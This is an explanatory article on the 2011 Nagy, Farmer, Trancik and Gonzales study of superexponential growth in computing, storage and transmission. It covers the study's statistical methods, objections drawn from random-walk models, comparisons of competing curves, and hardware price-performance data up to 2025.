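# Superexponential trends in information technology: the 2011 study by Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Gonzales

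## What did the study measure, and what was believed before it?

Progress in information technology is usually described as exponential, meaning that each year a dollar buys a fixed percentage more computing or storage than the year before. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that description against six historical series, five of which reach back into the nineteenth century, and rejected it for all six. The percentage had risen over time, so performance had doubled at shorter and shorter intervals.

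Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and John Paul Gonzales worked at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, and their co-author Jessika Trancik also held a post at MIT. Their paper appeared in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They contributed a statistical test for acceleration, though they did not claim to be the first to notice the acceleration itself. They ran the test on data from two researchers who had drawn the opposite conclusion.

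### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A device that scores 100 on some measure and improves by 41 percent a year reaches 200 after two years, 400 after four and 800 after six. The amounts added keep growing, but the doubling time (the time a quantity needs to double at its current growth rate) stays at two years. On a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical steps stand for equal multiplications, these points lie on a straight line. If the doublings instead take four years, then two, then one, the annual growth rate rises from 19 percent to 41 percent to 100 percent. This is superexponential growth, and it makes the line on the same chart bend upward. People loosely call both patterns "accelerating", but the dispute here is only about whether the line bends.

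The most famous straight line is Moore's law, named after the chip engineer Gordon Moore. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is about manufacturing cost. Putting more components on a circuit makes each component cheaper, until so many circuits come out faulty that the saving disappears. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. Nagy and colleagues describe the prediction as being about transistors per unit area, which is close to the popular version but not quite what Moore wrote.

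Ten years later, Moore (1975) analyzed what had driven the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design of circuits and devices. Moore saw room for perhaps one more factor of four from such design, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

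Moore's original law was a ten-year forecast about one manufacturing quantity, and his first revision slowed the predicted growth. Others later extended the law to almost every measure of hardware performance, using different doubling times but always assuming that the doubling time stayed constant. Nagy and colleagues tested this extended version.

### Earlier claims of acceleration

Several people had already plotted computing over a longer span and found that its growth had sped up. The database researcher Jim Gray showed such a chart in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). He multiplied operations per second by the bits handled in each operation and divided by the price of the system. This measure of performance per price doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, before transistors took over (about 10 percent growth a year). It doubled every 2.3 years between 1955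 and 1985, the era of discrete electronics (about 35 percent), and every year after 1985, when manufacturers were putting very large numbers of transistors on each chip (about 100 percent).

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil found a similar curve when he plotted the speed per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he estimated that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this pattern double exponential growth, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

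Gray and Kurzweil both give a doubling time of one year for the latest period, but their figures for the earliest period differ widely. Over forty years, Kurzweil's doubling time of three years would multiply performance about 10,000 times, while Gray's of seven years would multiply it about 50 times. Gray's figure is an average over a longer period, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that the early estimates depend heavily on which machines one picks and where one divides the periods.

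The economist William Nordhaus did the most thorough work in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He gathered data on 253 computing devices and expressed the speed of each as a multiple of what a person can do by hand. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only ten to 100 times faster than hand calculation, and productivity in computing rose by around 3 percent a year, which he thought was probably close to the average for the whole economy. His best estimate for when this trend broke was 1944, though the data could not firmly separate that year from the years around it. The cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, and by 64 percent a year after 1980. These are logarithmic rates, and they mean that price-performance doubled about every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second.

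His decade-by-decade figures are more uneven. The cost fell by 45 percent a year in the decade after 1945. The decline slowed in each of the next three decades, reaching 22 percent a year in the decade after 1975. It then sped up to 74 percent a year after 1985 and slowed to 61 percent after 1995. So computing sped up enormously over the century, but in two jumps separated by a long slowdown that Nordhaus could not explain. Nagy and colleagues later asked whether a break or a smooth curve better described their own series.

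The agreement among these three authors is weaker evidence than it seems. Gray took part of his data from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts' *computing hardware performance data collections* lists both Nordhaus's dataset and the one Nagy and colleagues used as expansions of Moravec's, so these studies covered the same machines to some extent.

### The case for a constant rate

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who built the dataset for the 2011 study, saw straight lines in it. In 2006 Koh and Magee, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, fitted this equation to each series:

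log *y*(*t*) = α + β*t* + ε(*t*)

Here *y* is performance in year *t*, α sets the starting level, β is the growth rate and ε is random scatter around the line. The doubling time is log 2 divided by β. Since β is constant, the equation can only describe a straight line. Fitting it gives one average growth rate for the whole century, and any curvature is counted as scatter.

When Koh and Magee extended the method to energy technology in 2008, they restated their finding that information technology had improved by 19 to 37 percent a year, which means a doubling time of between a little over two years and about four. They saw no discontinuities, even where one technology replaced another on a large scale, and no clear sign that progress was leveling off.

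Magee defended the constant rate that August at a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, described the trends as "noisy" exponentials and gave a reason to expect them. If engineers build each improvement from the capability they have already accumulated, each year's gain is proportional to the current level, which produces exponential growth. The main alternative he considered was the logistic curve, an S shape that flattens toward a ceiling. A logistic curve fitted to Moore's original data has a ceiling below 10,000, but the real figure was around a billion by 2008.

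That is a good argument against a slowdown, but it doesn't address a speed-up. Magee also argued that Moore had been lucky, because his prediction merely continued a trend that computing had followed for the previous 50 years. But those 50 years include 1944, and a single average over them would hide the break that Nordhaus reported.

### The six series

Koh and Magee organized their data by function. A functional performance metric measures what a technology does, regardless of which device does it. Punch cards and optical disks are very different devices, but both store bits, so they can be plotted on the same chart, which makes a century-long series possible. For each of three functions, Koh and Magee recorded a physical measure and a measure per dollar.

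| Function | Physical measure | Measure per dollar | Devices joined in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimeter | Megabits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometer and dollar | Single cable, coaxial cable, optical cable |
| Computation | Million instructions per second | Million instructions per second per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

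Dollar figures are in 2004 US dollars, adjusted for inflation with the GDP deflator. The last group of computers ranges from personal machines to supercomputers. Nagy and colleagues removed one data point, an AlphaServer supercomputer from 2001, after Magee confirmed that its entry was wrong. They acknowledged many gaps in the record but considered the collection unrivaled in scope and reliability.

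The six series provide closer to three independent confirmations than six, because the two measures for each function describe the same families of devices.

### Why only the records count

Like Koh and Magee before them, Nagy and colleagues kept only the points in each series that beat every earlier one. If five successive machines score 10, 8, 15, 12 and 40, the record series is 10, 15, 40. They did this because nobody has a full list of every calculator and computer ever sold, and an average over the known machines would depend on which records happened to survive. The best performance at a given date is well defined, and tracking it requires finding only the best machines.

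The data must include the best machine and the correct figure for it, but neither is certain for the early decades. Nordhaus obtained figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine differed by as much as a factor of three. He was judging his own collection, but it and Koh and Magee's both draw on a common earlier collection, and anyone looking for the speed of an 1890s calculator has the same few sources.

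Overestimates also distort a series of records more than underestimates do. An underestimated machine usually drops out of the series harmlessly, while an overestimated one stays in and shuts out the machines that follow. At 3 percent a year, a threefold overestimate equals about 37 years of real progress, so overestimating one calculator of 1890 could keep better-measured machines out of the series until about 1927. At the pace Nordhaus found after 1980, the same error would shut them out for less than two years. Such errors flatten the early part of the curve and exaggerate the later acceleration. Missing machines can exaggerate or understate the acceleration, depending on where the gaps fall. Because the early points are few and sit at the far end of the time axis, each strongly affects the shape of any curve drawn through the whole series.

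For computing, at least, errors of this size cannot account for the whole acceleration. Suppose the estimates for 1850 and 1940 were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions. Correcting them would add about 2.4 percentage points to the annual growth rate before the war, but the rate afterward was more than 30 points higher. Bad early data could still easily distort the shape and timing of the acceleration, which matters a good deal for choosing among curves.

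Another problem is that a record in raw speed may show only that somebody spent more on a bigger machine. In 2006 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors, and Nordhaus estimated that it was about 53,000 times as powerful as the best personal computer on his list. Greater speed did not mean better value, since another IBM supercomputer, with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004. A speed series that begins with office calculators and ends with supercomputers therefore mixes technical progress with growth in budgets. Storage density largely avoids this problem, because buying more disks does not put more bits into a cubic centimeter.

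The per-dollar series correct for the size of the purchase, but only partly for the wider effects of spending. A computer's price includes more than its computing power. Nordhaus noted that a Dell machine sold for $809 in late 2005 with a processor worth $218, and the rest of the price covered drives, ports, software and assembly. By his rough figures, excluding such extras would raise the annual fall in price over four decades from 45 to 48 percent, so including them makes recent progress look slower than it was. Research spending is harder to correct for. Magee put research and development on integrated circuits at $125 million in 1965 and $28 billion in 2004, and no series in the dataset divides by that spending. He thought it was mostly a result of progress, not its cause. If he was wrong, part of the rise in performance per dollar reflects the industry's increased spending on each year's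 improvement.

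## How did the authors show that growth was faster than exponential?

Koh and Magee's equation, log *y*(*t*) = α + β*t* + ε(*t*), rests on four assumptions about the data. The first two are that the logarithm of performance follows a straight line over time (linearity) and that one point's distance from the line doesn't help predict the next point's distance (independence). The other two are that the scatter around the line is as wide in 1900 as in 2000 (equal variance) and that it follows the bell-shaped normal distribution (normality). Nagy and colleagues examined the gaps between the fitted lines and the data in all six series and found that linearity and independence failed. They dropped those two assumptions and kept the others.

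The independence assumption matters because points that depend on one another carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so treating them as independent makes the estimates seem more precise than they are. Dependence is also hard to distinguish from curvature. If the true path curves upward, the data lie above a fitted straight line at both ends and below it in the middle, so neighboring points tend to miss the line on the same side. Noise that persists from year to year can produce the same pattern around a straight path.

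### A curve that can bend either way

To relax linearity, Nagy and colleagues used a family of transformations that the statisticians George Box and David Cox published in 1964. Statisticians normally use it to reshape data until a straight line fits. Nagy and colleagues left the data alone and bent the line instead:

*y*(*t*) = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ)

Here *y* is performance in year *t*, and α + β*t* is a straight line, as before. The formula adds a shape parameter, λ, which sets how the line bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential exp(α + β*t*), which is Koh and Magee's model. At λ = 1, performance rises by the same amount each year, which is much slower than exponential growth. When λ is below zero, growth is superexponential, and the formula gives the hyperbolic curve. For any λ, β is the growth rate when performance equals one unit, and α fixes the date when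 that happens.

Exponential growth is therefore one point on a continuous scale, and each series' position on it depends on the data, so the same procedure could have detected a slowdown.

The curve's behavior follows in a few steps. Write *u* for 1 + λ(α + β*t*), so that *y* = *u*^(1/λ) and *u* = *y*^λ. Differentiating *y* with respect to time gives

d*y*/d*t* = β*u*^(1/λ − 1) = β*y*^(1 − λ)

Dividing by *y* gives the growth rate, β*y*^(−λ), which is the same as β/*u*. If λ is negative, the growth rate rises as performance rises: better technology improves faster. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate (ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693):

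doubling time = (ln 2/β) × (1 + λ(α + β*t*))

The doubling time is a straight line in *t* with slope λ ln 2. When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β, when performance becomes infinite. This date is called the finite-time singularity.

Any negative λ, however small, makes the quantity reach infinity at a finite date. In the equation above, the quantity grows at a rate proportional to its own level raised to the power 1 − λ, which exceeds 1 when λ is negative. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates the results for various powers. At 0.999 the quantity never reaches infinity, at exactly 1 it grows exponentially, and at 1.001 it reaches infinity at a finite date.

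### A worked example

For a hypothetical technology with λ = −0.1 and a doubling time of ten years in 1900, the doubling time would fall by 0.0693 years every year.

| Year | Doubling time (years) | Annual growth rate | Performance (1900 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10.0 | 7% | 1 |
| 1950 | 6.5 | 11% | 70 |
| 2000 | 3.1 | 25% | 135,000 |
| 2030 | 1.0 | 102% | 11 billion |

The curve's doubling time reaches zero around 2044. The first doubling after 1900 takes 9.7 years, slightly less than ten because growth speeds up along the way. The next takes 9.0 years and the one after that 8.4. Each doubling takes about 6.7 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 144 years in total.

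The curve bends less than it may appear to from the table. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line between the 1900 and 2000 values would pass through about 370 in 1950, while the curve passes through 70. That is a fivefold difference, compared with a 135,000-fold rise in performance over the century.

### What the six series showed

Nagy and colleagues fitted the curve to each series separately. In all six, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so they rejected the constant rate.

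The fits also gave a singularity date for each series, but Nagy and colleagues considered the uncertainties far too large for the dates to mean anything. A century of data can be enough to show that λ is negative but still leave the date uncertain by decades, because small changes in λ move it so far. In the invented example, the doubling time in 2000 is 3.1 years, λ is −0.1, and the singularity falls in 2044. With the same doubling time in 2000, the singularity moves to the late 2080s if λ is −0.05 and to about 2030 if λ is −0.15.

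Another reason to ignore the dates is that the singularity came from the choice of curve. The data made λ negative, and every superexponential curve in this family has a singularity. Some other kinds of superexponential growth have none. For example, the table in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a quantity that grows in proportion to its level times the logarithm of its level, which accelerates forever but is finite at every date.

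Nagy and colleagues also distinguished their singularity, a division by zero, from the "technological singularity" that Kurzweil and others have predicted. One precedent they cited for the mathematical kind is a 1960 article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. Its title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed without the population becoming infinite, because population growth slowed long before then.

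### Could chance have bent the lines?

A significant λ is only as good as the model of the noise around the curve. Nagy and colleagues let errors in nearby years resemble each other, according to this rule for their covariance (a measure of how far two quantities move together):

Cov(ε(*t*), ε(*t*′)) = σ² exp(−|*t* − *t*′|/ρ)

The variance σ² sets how wide the scatter is, and the correlation time ρ sets how long a deviation lasts. If ρ were ten years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.90, errors ten years apart 0.37, and errors thirty years apart 0.05. Nagy and colleagues tried three other rules and chose this one because it fitted best. It also works when there are gaps in the record, since the correlation depends only on the time between two points.

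Under this rule the scatter never widens, so performance always tends to return to the trend. A technology that jumps ahead must then improve more slowly than usual until the trend catches up. This is a substantial assumption, because engineers normally retain what they learn from a breakthrough, and one could as easily expect progress to continue at the usual pace from the new, higher level.

One of the study's own authors later came to prefer that second picture. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift. Applied to performance, their basic model is

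log *y*(*t*) = log *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

where μ is the average growth rate and *n*(*t*) is a random shock in year *t*. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate and nothing pulls the series back. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting what came next, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way the random walk predicts, and the model forecast better on average than a fixed trend with fading shocks, especially over short horizons. They could not settle the matter with a direct statistical test, because many of their series had only 15 or 20 points.

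If shocks accumulate, a series can look curved even when its underlying growth rate never changes. A few unlucky decades early on and a few lucky ones later will bend it upward, and standard tests are bad at distinguishing this from a real change in growth. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted straight lines to random walks with no trend. The lines appeared to explain about 44 percent of the variation however long the series was, and the usual tests were strongly biased toward finding a trend. A standard correction for correlated errors only partly removed the bias. *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend* (2019) extends the problem to polynomials in time, which include curves. When these are fitted to a pure random walk, the usual tests become virtually certain to find the terms significant as the sample grows.

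Chance can bend the curve more when a technology is more volatile. Farmer and Lafond measured volatility as the standard deviation of the yearly change in log cost, and found 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disk drives and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips. At its midpoint, a century-long random walk typically differs from the straight line between its endpoints by five times its yearly volatility. For disk drives that is 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of five, which is the size of the bend in the invented example. A curve that gentle would therefore not be evidence of acceleration in a technology as volatile as disk drives. But technologies that improve more slowly also tend to be less volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly three-quarters of the rate of improvement, so the six series may have been much less volatile in their slow early decades than modern memory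 chips are.

Drift could have changed the shape of the curve for computing, but it is very unlikely to have produced the acceleration by itself. Nordhaus's growth rates (3 percent a year before 1944, 37 percent until 1980 and 64 percent after that) put performance in 1944 more than 40,000 times below a straight line from 1900 to 2000. Even if computing had been as volatile as DRAM for the whole century, that gap would be more than five standard deviations. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to be followed by others in the same direction, and allowing for this reduces the gap to about four standard deviations.

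This calculation does not cover storage and transmission. The fact that all six series bend upward mildly supports faster-than-exponential growth in those two, since a random walk would bend downward as often as upward. The support is only mild because the six series describe just three functions, and three independent random walks would all bend upward one time in eight.

A long fitted correlation time, ρ, could strengthen the case. Under the study's noise model, the variance of the change in the error over τ years is 2σ²(1 − exp(−τ/ρ)). If ρ is much longer than the series, this is close to 2σ²τ/ρ, which grows in proportion to time, as it does in a random walk, where shocks accumulate. If the fit had chosen a ρ of a century or more and λ had still been significantly negative, the finding would have held even with noise much like the kind Farmer and Lafond describe. A short ρ would not show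 this, because a flexible curve can fit slow drift and leave only short-lived errors. Nagy and colleagues explain how they chose the rule but do not discuss the values of ρ it produced.

Even a long ρ would not fully answer the objection. Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, examined straight-line trends whose errors do return to the trend, but slowly. Standard methods then give confidence intervals that are much too narrow. When they corrected for this in growth rates for 128 countries, most of the intervals were wide. The same problem probably affects intervals for λ, since slow noise is at least as easy to confuse with a slow bend as with a slope. The six rejections are thus less secure than their significance levels suggest, particularly outside computing.

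In a footnote, Farmer and Lafond cited the 2011 study, along with Nordhaus, as evidence that computers had improved superexponentially over long spans. They inferred that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. They did not retest the six series or use the random walk to challenge the 2011 result. Their inference would reconcile the two papers, because a constant rate can forecast well for a decade or two even if the rate changes over a century. In the invented example, the annual growth rate takes 50 years to go from 7 to 11 percent, and few 20-year series could reveal that change.

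Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no general acceleration either. If progress were accelerating, forecasts that assumed a constant rate would be too pessimistic. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and further ahead progress was slightly slower than forecast. But most of the 53 technologies were chemicals, and only a handful were computer hardware, so this is weak evidence about information technology.

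### A possible mechanism

The curve is convenient, but Nagy and colleagues also showed in an appendix that it follows from a model of how innovations arrive.

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that an innovation has arrived by time *t*. In the model, unit cost, 1/*y*, depends only on this probability. It is never negative and falls as *F* rises. A further assumption is that the costs of independent technologies add up. The chance that two such technologies have both arrived is the product of their separate chances, so the cost function has to turn products into sums. Only the logarithm does that, so unit cost is −log *F*(*t*), up to a constant factor. If each of two independent technologies has a 50 percent chance of having arrived, each costs 0.69 on this scale. The chance that both have arrived is 25 percent, and together they cost 1.39, twice as much as one.

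The next step concerns what an innovation needs. Suppose it has many requirements, such as a new material, a manufacturing process and a circuit design, and arrives only when the last of them is ready. Its arrival time is then the latest of many random dates. If the requirements are numerous and sufficiently independent, the latest date usually follows an extreme-value distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual dates:

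*F*(*t*) = exp{−(1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(−1/λ)}

The unit cost is −log *F*(*t*), and the curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted is one divided by the unit cost. Of the three types of extreme-value distribution, the Gumbel (λ = 0) gives exponential growth, the Fréchet (λ > 0) gives slower growth, and the reversed Weibull (λ < 0) gives superexponential growth.

The reversed Weibull distribution has a latest possible date, by which the innovation is certain to have arrived. In this model that date is the singularity, when the cost falls to zero and performance becomes infinite. The mechanism gives superexponential growth if the arrival times have a suitable upper limit and ordinary exponential growth if they follow the Gumbel distribution. Nagy and colleagues inferred which case applied from the negative λ they had already estimated, so the mechanism does not explain why growth was superexponential.

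The cost assumption is the hardest to accept. Nagy and colleagues interpret it in terms of information. An early innovation is surprising, and they take the size of an innovation to be proportional to how surprising its timing is. But there is no obvious engineering reason for the price of a megabit to depend on the logarithm of a probability. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a better manufacturing process can bring several requirements within reach at once.

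Nagy and colleagues offered the mechanism only as a possible explanation and did not test it. A test would need dates for the separate requirements behind many innovations, and their data cover only finished devices. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) counts how often new attempts beat the previous best in nine systems. Records came more often than they would if each attempt were an independent draw from a fixed distribution, but less often than if each had a constant chance of success. This result neither supports nor refutes the mechanism, because those draws are levels of performance, whereas the draws in Nagy and colleagues' appendix are dates. The feedback equation d*y*/d*t* = β*y*^(1 − λ) yields the same curve without hidden requirements, so a good fit cannot show which process produced it.

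## Which faster curve is right, and did the acceleration continue?

Ruling out a constant growth rate doesn't settle which curve should replace it. Nagy and colleagues fitted two more curves to each series alongside the hyperbolic one. The piecewise exponential consists of two straight lines on a logarithmic chart, joined in year τ:

log *y*(*t*) = α + β*t* + γ(*t* − τ)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*)

*I*(*t*) is 0 up to year τ and 1 after it, so the growth rate is β before the break and β + γ afterward. The double exponential, which Kurzweil had proposed, is

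log *y*(*t*) = ζ + exp(η + θ*t*) + ε(*t*)

Its growth rate is θ exp(η + θ*t*), which rises by the same percentage every year.

These differences barely show within the data, but they greatly affect any forecast. For the hypothetical technology whose doubling time fell from ten years in 1900 to about three in 2000, a double exponential and a piecewise exponential with a break in 1950 can both match the hyperbolic curve exactly in 1900, 1950 and 2000. Over that century, performance rises 135,000-fold, yet the double exponential stays within 20 percent of the hyperbolic curve and the piecewise curve stays within about a factor of two. By 2030, the three curves are far apart.

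| Curve | Doubling time | Parameters | Growth from 2000 to 2030 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | Constant | 4 | 35-fold |
| Piecewise exponential | Changes once, then stays constant | 6 | 93-fold |
| Double exponential | Shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, never reaching zero | 5 | 1,200-fold |
| Hyperbolic | Shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero | 5 | 83,000-fold |

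Each parameter count includes two for the noise, σ² and ρ.

### How the curves scored

Extra parameters let a curve follow the data more closely even when they capture only noise. Nagy and colleagues therefore compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each parameter:

BIC = ln(*n*) × *k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of data points, *k* is the number of parameters, and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. With 30 data points, each parameter adds 3.4 to the score. The piecewise curve has one more parameter than the hyperbolic curve, so it must make the data about 5.5 times as probable to match its score.

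It did better than that in five of the six series, all except raw transmission speed. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four of the six, but the gaps were too small to rank the three curves. Nagy and colleagues rejected only the plain exponential.

The curves nearly tie, and the piecewise one doesn't accelerate after its break, so the data were compatible with progress that had sped up once, perhaps decades earlier, and then continued at a constant rate. Rejecting a constant rate for the whole century therefore doesn't show that growth was still accelerating at the end of it.

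Nagy and colleagues nevertheless distrusted the piecewise curve. If a technology can switch trends once, nothing in the equation prevents it from switching again, so they expected the curve to forecast poorly. They also quoted a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that anyone who picks the segments by hand can tell whatever story they like. To avoid that, they estimated the break date from the data and declined to interpret the resulting dates as technological revolutions. Their own hyperbolic curve has a related weakness. Performance cannot become infinite, so if that curve is right, the trend must change before the singularity.

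There is also a statistical objection to their test for a break. They used a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under two models, and it favored the piecewise curve over the plain exponential in all six series. But under a plain exponential γ is zero, so τ drops out of the equation and the break date has no meaning. The manual for the statistics program Stata describes such a date as "not identified under the null hypothesis". Searching for the best date amounts to trying many possible breaks and keeping the one that fits best. Counting τ as one ordinary parameter does not properly allow for that search, so the p-values tend to be too small. *Regression Kink with an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2017) developed methods for this shape, two joined lines with an unknown break, six years after the study.

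This objection does not apply to the main finding. In the hyperbolic family, the exponential is the case λ = 0, where the other parameters keep their meaning, and testing λ does not require searching for a date. The result still depends on the noise model.

### Forecasting instead of fitting

BIC scores a curve on the same data used to fit it, and Nagy and colleagues called such fits unreliable. A stricter test is to forecast data that the curve was not fitted to. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They made forecasts from different past dates, fitting each rule only to the data before each date, as Farmer and Lafond later did.

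They compared six rules. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other four rules used annual production, combined two of these influences, or applied Wright's law with a one-year delay.

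Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, cost falls by 20 percent every three years, which is the exponential decline over time described by Moore's law. The size of the errors depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the rule.

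A rule from Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecasting errors. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison because it was overfitted, meaning that it fitted accidents in the data as if they were part of the trend. Overfitting is also a reason for caution about the piecewise curve's narrow lead, since that curve has the most parameters.

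The 2013 test did not settle which curve from the 2011 study fits best, because it included none of the three faster ones. Its series also covered only 10 to 39 years each, too short to reveal a gradual bend. From these shorter series, the researchers concluded that information technology improves faster than other technologies but follows the same kind of curve.

### The case for constant rates after 2011

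Magee continued to defend the constant rate. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee propose a "Generalized Moore's Law", under which every technology improves exponentially over the long term at its own roughly constant rate. They estimated rates for 1,757 technologies, from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for a branch of network management. They inferred these rates from how central each technology's patents are in the patent citation network, a method earlier work had checked against 30 technologies with measured performance. The method gives a single rate per technology, so it cannot show whether that rate changed.

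Their direct evidence comes from earlier performance studies, especially Farmer and Lafond's random-walk study. But their list of supporting studies omits the 2011 paper and includes Nordhaus, even though he found a break in the 1940s. The list supports steady growth over a few decades better than it supports steady growth over a century.

Singh and colleagues are more persuasive about S-curves. In two well-known cases, disk drives and the optical equipment that prints chips, researchers found that an apparent leveling-off was specific to individual firms or did not last. Singh and colleagues argue that a short stretch of a noisy exponential can look like an S-curve. By the same reasoning, an accelerating curve can look exponential over a short period.

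### Hardware after 2005

Two decades of newer hardware data allow an informal test of the three curves. If growth were still hyperbolic or double exponential, doubling times would have kept shrinking.

Doubling times for memory lengthened. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014) report that the amount of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, that a dollar buys grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then slowed. They cite a textbook account in which the capacity of a DRAM chip doubled every 1.5 years for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of SRAM, a faster and more expensive kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterward.

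Hard disks, which are part of the 2011 study's storage series, had been getting exponentially cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat up to the time Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote. To them, computations per dollar still appeared to be growing exponentially in an extended version of Koh and Magee's data, although processor clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially in 2004.

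A longer series shows that computing slowed too. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. Coyle and Hampton matched the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, to scores on four standard benchmarks. They also analyzed graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once and now do most AI work. They report rates in base-10 logarithms (19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 points a year for CPUs), which convert as follows.

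| Period | CPUs: annual fall in cost | CPUs: doubling time of price-performance | GPUs: annual fall in cost | GPUs: doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 years | – | – |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.4 years | 28% (from 2006) | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years | 17% | 3.7 years |

The last CPU figure exaggerates the slowdown, because computing became more expensive on one of the four benchmarks after 2015. On the other three, the cost of computing fell by an average of about 9 percent a year, still less than half their earlier pace. For CPUs and GPUs combined, it fell by 4 to 17 percent a year after 2015, depending on how much computing had moved to GPUs, which Coyle and Hampton had to assume. They date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, and raw performance did keep improving at the same pace until then on the two benchmarks that measure how well chips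 run many tasks at once. But in their cost figures for CPUs, the decline had already slowed by half after 2005.

Chips for AI have done better. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* tracks how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After inflation, it bought 49 percent more each year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), still gave this as the current rate in November 2026. But price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with one such jump are not enough to show whether growth is accelerating.

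Epoch AI also compares two NVIDIA chips over a longer period. The GB300, on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is also an improvement of about 49 percent a year. A comparison of two chips gives only a crude trend, but it shows no sign of acceleration.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2007 to 2025. The speed of each year's best chip at low-precision arithmetic grew by 69 percent a year, slightly less than the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. Launch prices rose by 23 percent a year, so performance per dollar grew by about 37 percent a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Part of the speed gain came from circuits added specifically for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a constant growth rate,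 so they did not test for acceleration either.

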